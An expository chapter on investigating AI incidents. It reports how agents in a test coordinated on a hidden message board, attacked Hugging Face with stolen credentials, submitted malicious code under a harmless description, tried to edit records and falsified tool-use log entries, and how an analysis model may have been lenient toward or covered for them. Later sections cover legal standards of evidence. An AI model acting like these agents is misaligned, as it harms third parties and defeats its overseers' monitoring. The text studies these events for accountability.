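Agents could also have tampered with the message board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator powers over the system that hosted it. The investigators found attempts in the transcripts to edit or delete messages, but none that succeeded. They consider it unlikely that agents changed the board significantly, but cannot rule it out because they had no transcripts from after 13 July.

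### GPT-5.6 Sol as analyst and subject

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, and the investigators relied on the same model to analyse it. Of the 1,196 transcripts in the final batch, 122 came from Sol and the rest from the research model.

Sol searched the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for a single kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human. It listed the relevant entries in each stretch of text, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents running on Sol then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up their conclusions. The investigators themselves read many of the messages, as well as transcript passages, most of which the agents had picked out. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for some searches the investigators didn't have time to read much of it.

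They describe several kinds of failure. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for attempts to warn humans returned ten examples, but only three to six were real, and in those the agents under investigation had only considered giving a warning.

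Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was examining. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description. Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission. This error is worse than a random one because it consistently makes the agents' conduct look better than it was. It might reflect leniency towards related models or a general tendency of language models, and only a comparison with another vendor's model could show which.

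The investigators caught no analysis agent lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it recognised as out of bounds, and the investigators worried that reading about this cooperation could prompt it to cover for the agents in the transcripts.

They reply that a similar investigation in the time they had would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if each had only one million, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 of them. OpenAI's models could in principle process that much in under four minutes at the limit it allowed on the last visit, 400 million tokens a minute.

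This is a good reason to use AI, but not necessarily OpenAI's own models. The investigators mention only OpenAI models in their account of the analysis. Sending the transcripts to a competitor's model would have exposed OpenAI's secrets, but running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that problem. The investigators could also have planted faults in some transcripts to see how many the sweeps found. They report spot checks but no miss rate, so it is unclear how many relevant events the sweeps overlooked.

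### Grading the inquiry

The grades below, on Ghanem and Al-Bander's three axes of independence, are an interpretation of the inquiry's published terms. Neither the investigators nor OpenAI graded the inquiry on these axes, and others might reasonably grade it differently.

| Axis | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | 2 | METR and Redwood are separate from OpenAI and took no fee. But OpenAI invited them, controlled the scope and could have ended their access, so a 3 is out of reach |
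| Substrate | 0 | For the Sol transcripts, the analyst and the subject were the same model. The research model's transcripts alone would get a 1 |
| Evidence | 1 | OpenAI supplied the logs, and no outside witness held hashes of them |

The evidence grade could be lower still for the question about the agents' reasoning, because the answer relies on what the agents themselves wrote.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so the inquiry gets a 0, the same as an agent that reports on itself. That is too harsh, because three experienced researchers designed the searches, checked some of the results and kept asking about missing data, none of which counts under the rubric. But the grade does reflect a real weakness, since only the spot checks had much chance of revealing whether Sol shared the research model's blind spots or tended to protect it.

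### The dispute over independence

Some critics argue that the inquiry should not be called independent. OpenAI chose the dates, could cut the text and supplied the computing, and the investigators need its goodwill to take part in the next inquiry. The company also benefits from the label, which it used in its public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some of these critics want a law requiring AI companies to admit investigators after serious incidents, on terms like those for plane crashes in the United States.

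Other critics are more concerned about gaps in the evidence. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI wiped an earlier message board, so they could say little about how the agents first came to cooperate. They also did not have the research model, so they could not run experiments on it.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say these concerns influenced judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stand by its substantive claims. They also praise OpenAI for bringing them in while its own investigation was under way and for sharing more data than it had planned to.

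The history of the three visits supports both sides. OpenAI provided the missing transcripts, and its own check helped show how many were missing. But the investigators had no right to them. On 3 August they asked for broader data, and offered to publish without it as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI at first chose to have them publish without it, saying that the full data would take much longer to assemble. If OpenAI had not changed its mind, the investigators would have published with a copy of the message board, but their transcripts would have shown how only about 30% of the messages about the attack were written.

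### OpenAI's parallel report

OpenAI published its own 37-page technical report on 26 August, the same day the investigators published their 91-page report. OpenAI had help from outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, and its report also covers the earlier warning signs, the technical details of the attack and the company's response. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI drew on their work, and the investigators relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the inquiries had been separate.

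The reports can be compared on the times of four events (all in UTC).

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the main message board, 8 July | About 23:00 | 16:01 |
| Discovery of working Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | About 09:40 | 09:41 |
| First files read from a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 04:40 | 04:38 |
| First commands run on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 16:00 | 16:07 |

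The last three pairs differ by only minutes, which somewhat supports the rebuilt times. The seven-hour difference in the first row is probably a matter of definition. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that started the board posted its first message about seven hours after discovering that it could create entries, so OpenAI may have dated the first test entry. It is harder to explain the difference in the number of working credentials the agent found on 10 July, which the investigators put at two and OpenAI at 14.

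#### Why the agents attacked

The reports give different motives for the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of meeting on the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. According to their chains of thought, they still expected to fail because they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. The investigators conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

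OpenAI's summary, published the same day as its technical report, is closer to the investigators' view. In it, OpenAI still calls looking up solutions a primary driver of the incident, but adds that many agents kept working on the attack days after they had the flag, because of what they believed about the scorer.

The transcripts establish that agents could produce the flags before the attack. Their motive is inferred from weaker evidence. An analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined at the busiest time and labelled their reasons. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they note that the two motives were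 often hard to separate. The agents' written reasons may also differ from what drove their behaviour.

OpenAI still has the research model's weights in restricted storage, so it could test the explanation with a counterfactual replay. It could run the model on the same tasks in a sealed simulation, tell half the agents that the scorer checks only the flag, and see whether fewer of those agents attack than in the other half.

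#### Whether the falsified entries reached the logs

OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The investigators found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors use a different log from those transcripts, or if OpenAI and the investigators counted different cases. Neither report resolves this, which matters for later inquiries because OpenAI now relies heavily on monitoring to catch this kind of behaviour.

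#### How firm the other findings are

The most reliable numbers come from searches that anyone with the data could repeat. The figure of about 1,200 agents is based mainly on a plain text search, which found 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it relies on GPT-5.6 Sol to classify agents as attackers.

Both reports attribute much of the behaviour to impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The explanation is plausible, but some of the unsolved tasks may have been possible. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board, so persistence probably contributed too.

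After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, and found that a model's tendency to break into systems could fall more than 100-fold. This is the closest thing to a counterfactual test in either report, but it changed the instructions and the software together, so it does not show which of them mattered. OpenAI does not say which model it tested.

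Outsiders would struggle to repeat the investigation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues summarise the prompt, including the rule that agents should use only the specified flaw, but do not reproduce it.

Only OpenAI has explained why nobody stopped the agents sooner, because the investigators could not examine how the company had handled the early warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the internal server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) focuses on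 these missed warnings.

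## Reporting findings that a court or regulator can test

The two reports on the Hugging Face attack gave different motives for it, and nobody outside OpenAI could run the experiment that might show which was right. A forensic report is more useful if someone who disputes a finding can locate the records behind it, repeat the tests and look for a mistake.

Courts already expect human experts to report their findings in a form that can be tested. In English civil cases, an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client paying them. The report has to separate facts the expert knows first-hand from facts that others supplied, name whoever carried out each test, and summarise the range of opinion where experts differ. US federal courts require the report to include the reasons for each opinion, the data the expert considered and the expert's fee. The same form suits a report on an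 automated decision, provided it also identifies every AI tool that ran a test or searched the records.

### The finding on the twice-paid invoice

Each finding needs its own records, the most plausible rival explanation, and the test that separated the two. For the invoice, using the invented results from earlier sections, they would be:

| Finding | Records | Rival explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
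| The agent paid a settled invoice | Tool calls; the bank's record of both payments | The agent was retrying a failed transfer | The lookup returned "settled" before the second payment, and the supplier confirmed the first |
| The new model version ran | Identifiers in the provider's responses; its deployment log | The provider had not yet switched this customer over | The new version reproduced the output in 38 of 50 replays, the old one in none of 50 |
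| The payment depended on the note | The prompt as the model received it; replay logs | The new version would have paid anyway | The new version paid in 118 of 200 replays with the note and 31 of 200 without it |
| The payment depended on the update | The same prompt; replay logs for both versions | The note would have misled either version | With the note, the new version paid in 118 of 200 replays and the old one in 20 of 200 |

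The finding itself can be short:

> On 17 March the purchasing agent paid invoice 4471 (€18,600) a second time, into an account ending 902 that the supplier does not recognise. The agent had already received a result showing the invoice as settled. It probably would not have paid again if the note of 12 March had not been in the supplier's file, or if it had been running the model version in use before 10 March. The evidence does not establish who wrote the note.

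The report should state that "probably" here means more likely than not. The replays support the word in both sentences, since the lower limits on the two probabilities of necessity are 0.74 and 0.83. They do not support a stronger word such as "certainly", because the new version sometimes paid without the note.

The two findings also do not quite support saying that the payment probably needed both the note and the new version, so a lawyer who merged them into one sentence would be claiming more than the investigator found. Of every 118 runs that paid, up to 31 might have paid without the note and up to 20 might have paid under the old version. If those are different runs, only 67 of the 118 (57%) needed both, and the 95% interval for that figure is about 43% to 67%, which includes values below 50%.

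The report also has to list the gaps in its evidence. The company kept its own record of the payment, so its staff could have changed the record without detection unless an outsider held a hash of it. The replays used simulated tools, and the investigator relied on the provider to supply the model versions it named. The payment log is also missing three payments from March.

If an AI auditor searched the log for other duplicates, the report should include that auditor's test results.

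### Who answers for the opinion

Ghanem and Al-Bander's procedure requires a named person to sign the opinion. The signer may rely on other people's work, as experts often do, but must be able to explain it under questioning. For the invoice, the signer should know why the replays began before the agent opened the supplier's file, and what would have gone wrong if they had begun later.

A signature gives little assurance if the signatory has not checked the work. The Hugging Face investigators admitted that they had not read everything their AI agents wrote, which lets readers give less weight to findings based on unread pages. A signatory could go further by stating which records a person read in full, which a person sampled, and which only an AI system examined.

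The signatory is responsible for whether the evidence supports the finding about the note. Whether the company, its insurer or the model provider bears the €18,600 loss depends on contracts and law, and the technical report should leave that question to others.

### The Post Office Horizon case

A report is limited by the records its author can obtain, and the system's operator often holds those records. The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu ran, across its UK branches in 2000. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 claimants argued that Horizon had caused shortfalls. The High Court largely agreed in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* in December 2019 (Fraser, 2019).

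Mr Justice Fraser found that software errors had caused false shortfalls on numerous occasions. He called the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, "not remotely robust", and considered its successor's robustness questionable. The version in use from 2017 was much better, but its quality was no evidence about the earlier ones. Likewise, a provider that has fixed a weakness in an AI model cannot use tests of the current version to show how the old one behaved.

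The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, traced errors from Fujitsu's records of individual incidents. The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, started from Horizon's overall reliability, which could not show what had caused any particular shortfall. The Post Office's lawyers suggested to Coyne that a sub-postmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to suffer a loss from a Horizon error. Fraser rejected this, pointing to the many incident records that showed possible effects on branch accounts. Even if the estimate had been right, a system that processes enormous numbers of transactions can be reliable on average and still produce many false shortfalls.

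#### Remote access and missing logs

Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete branch transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Horizon's chief architect gave evidence that a transaction they inserted could look like the sub-postmaster's own work. The Post Office had disputed much of this before the trial.

Horizon kept no logs of its most privileged users before 2009. From then until July 2015, it recorded when those users logged on and off but not what they did. The experts found that staff used one especially powerful role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, but it is still unknown how often anyone altered a branch's accounts. Fraser treated this lack of evidence as support for the finding that the controls were inadequate, and the Post Office could not use it to prove that alterations were rare.

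#### The audit data that nobody consulted

Horizon kept a good record of what happened in branches. Fujitsu held an audit store that recorded each keystroke and was designed to let staff read entries but not rewrite them. In disputes, however, the Post Office usually relied on management reports drawn from other systems.

In October 2012, a customer at the Lepton post office paid a telephone bill of £76.09, and the management data indicated that the sub-postmaster had then reversed the payment. The sub-postmaster paid the Post Office the money but denied making the reversal, and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer later consulted the audit data, which showed that the sub-postmaster had not made it.

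The Post Office argued that checking the audit store for every correction would be disproportionate. It issued more than 100,000 corrections a year, and Fujitsu charged for requests above an annual allowance. Fraser accepted that routine corrections did not need this check, but held that the Post Office should have consulted the audit data whenever a sub-postmaster disputed the accounts. Someone investigating the invoice should likewise work from the full prompt and tool calls, even if the company's dashboard has a convenient summary.

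Fujitsu's internal error records were also important, and many arrived late. In one, from February 2006, an employee wrote that a problem had "been around for years". In September 2019, months after the trial ended, Fujitsu disclosed about 5,000 entries from its log of known errors. An equivalent request about an AI agent would cover the provider's incident reports, failed safety tests and complaints from other customers about the same model version.

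#### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. An earlier statute had required whoever relied on computer evidence to prove that the computer was working properly, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, with effect from 2000, as the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches. Supporters of the repeal reasonably argued that it was a burden to prove that every cash register and telephone exchange worked, even when nobody doubted it.

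In the Horizon prosecutions, the presumption left defendants to produce evidence of a fault when the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all of it. Sub-postmasters could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60. The Post Office also contributed to the convictions by failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and disclose what it knew, although prosecutors have a duty to disclose evidence that helps the defence. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, largely because of these failures.

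The Post Office had settled the civil case for £57.75 million a few days before the 2019 judgment. In May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland passed its own Act. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. The barrister Paul Marshall and several colleagues had already proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose known errors and audit reports.

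The presumption fits a language model even less well. The purchasing agent may have been working as its provider designed it to, with no crash or corrupted file, when it paid an invoice that had already been settled. Proof that the software ran normally would be weak evidence that its decision was right.

### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, crashed at a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, was reaching for a phone he had dropped, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla.

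The missing evidence was a "collision snapshot", a file of video and sensor data from the moments around the crash. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the data. Electrek (2025), in an account hostile to Tesla but drawn from the trial transcript, reports that the car sent the snapshot to Tesla's server within about three minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy.

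The plaintiffs obtained the car's Autopilot computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. TechSpot's *Hacker's intervention exposes Tesla crash records, shifts legal precedent* reports that the hacker warned that switching the computer on could destroy the evidence, and worked from a forensic copy instead. The hacker found the data within minutes; the car had marked it for deletion but not yet overwritten it. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025) quotes the *Washington Post* on a second discovery, confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

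The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing evidence. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. The confirmation of receipt proves that the data reached Tesla's server, but it does not show what the employees who answered the plaintiffs knew.

The recovered data showed that the car had registered the pedestrians, and the plaintiffs used it to make a video reconstruction for the trial. In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Juries do not give reasons, so it is uncertain how much the data contributed to the verdict. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), two experts on vehicle technology focused on other failings,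 such as letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Neither suggested that the alleged deletion had inflamed the jury. Tesla called the verdict wrong and asked the trial judge to overturn it, but the judge refused in February 2026.

An investigator can look in other systems for similar proof that a message was received. If the purchasing company's gateway recorded a request number from the model provider on 17 March, the provider could not plausibly deny having received the prompt. The provider might have deleted the prompt since then, but the investigator would know what to ask for and when it existed.

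### What affected people can demand

The plaintiffs in Florida needed a hacker because they did not have the file. European Union law provides a right to an explanation and a right to the evidence itself, but each covers a limited group.

| Source | Who can use it | What they can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | A person subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | An account of how the system used their data |
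| AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom a decision based on a listed high-risk system seriously affects | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
| Product Liability Directive | A person claiming compensation for injury, damaged private property or lost private data | Relevant evidence that the defendant holds |

#### Explanations of automated decisions

Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes the leading case on the first right. A customer could not get a mobile phone contract in Austria because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and asked how the assessment worked. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied.

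Giving the customer only an algorithm or a complex formula is not enough, because the customer has to be able to understand the decision and challenge it. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* says it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reads the ruling more strictly, as requiring companies to include this in the explanation. Showing the effect of different data is close to a counterfactual test, which for an agent would take repeated replays.

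The ruling also requires a company to explain the result its system actually produced if it reported a different one to the customer, as Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* points out. A fluent account that a language model writes afterwards would therefore not be enough unless it described what the system had done. A company that claims trade secrets has to show the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

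Article 86 of the AI Act requires organisations to give a clear and meaningful explanation of some decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system, such as refusing someone a job or a loan. The article is outside the chapter whose duties the EU postponed in 2026, but it depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system, so it is unclear how much use anyone can make of it before December 2027.

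#### Evidence for a compensation claim

The new Product Liability Directive comes closest to addressing the problem in the Tesla case. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate.

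The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. The sub-postmasters were in the opposite position, because the courts presumed that the computer was working and they had to find evidence against it.

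None of the three would help the purchasing company, because it is not an individual, its loss is purely financial, and paying suppliers is not a listed high-risk use. It would have to rely on its contract with the model provider, so that contract should include a right to logs, the retired model version and supervised replays.

### Whether an AI system's conclusion is evidence

Suppose an AI auditor concludes that the note caused the second payment. The company could give that conclusion to a court as evidence, or treat it as a lead for a human expert to check. US federal courts have no special rule for the first option. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert opinions to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods, and it applies when a human expert relies on an AI system. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the rule does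 not clearly apply when a party offers the output directly, or through a witness who ran the system without knowing how it works.

The committee that Furman chairs drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap, and published it for comment in August 2025. The revised draft of May 2026 would apply Rule 702's standards to AI output and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies with a low error rate. The accompanying note tells judges to consider:

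- whether testers validated the system in conditions similar to the case
- what records it keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it

The draft may never become law. In May 2026, the committee decided to consult technical experts before going further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

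The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony already cover complex computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the first version would encourage parties to offer unreliable AI evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered this kind of objection in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, arguing that courts can already admit such evidence without a human expert. If she is right, courts could still do so if the rule were dropped.

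*Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft rules under which an Ontario court could require a party to identify the AI system, its training data, its inputs and prompts, and evidence of its reliability. Prompts are contentious because they may reveal a lawyer's strategy. A party could withhold them, but the judge might then exclude the evidence. Justice Peter Lauwers, who leads the drafting, gives the example that asking an AI system about an employee's productivity would produce a different answer from asking about the employee's lack of productivity. Similarly, instructing an AI auditor to find proof that the note caused the payment could slant its report.

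#### The arguments on each side

The best argument for admitting an AI system's conclusion is that courts can measure its reliability. A tester can give an AI auditor thousands of cases with known answers, which is impossible with most human experts. The opposing party can also rerun the auditor with different instructions. Courts already accept readings from instruments whose workings few witnesses could explain. Requiring a human to endorse each result may add little if that person only repeats what the system wrote.

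The main argument against admitting an AI system's findings as evidence is that nobody can cross-examine the system. A lawyer can question a language model, but its answers are new text and may not reveal how it reached the original conclusion. Furman warns that the other side may find AI output harder to attack than an expert's testimony, and suggests that judges tell juries not to assume a machine is right. Error rates are a more immediate obstacle. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the best model found the faulty step in only about half of short traces, so its unaided finding on the invoice would be weak evidence even if a court admitted it.

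Audit regulators keep responsibility with people. In the United States, auditing standards make the partner in charge of a financial audit responsible for it, whatever tools the team uses. The UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025, alongside a review of the six largest firms. The review found that the firms were not formally monitoring how automated tools affected the quality of their audits, which can leave partners signing audits without knowing how well the tools performed.

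How much human checking a conclusion needs depends partly on what it claims. If the AI auditor points to the line in the trace where the lookup returned "settled", anyone can read the line, and the auditor's error rate hardly matters. Supporting a claim that the note caused the payment requires the replays, which an expert can describe and the opposing party can repeat. A claim that the logs contain no other suspicious payments is the hardest to check, because no single record can confirm it. Someone has to search the payments again by another method, or the court has to rely on the auditor's measured miss rate.
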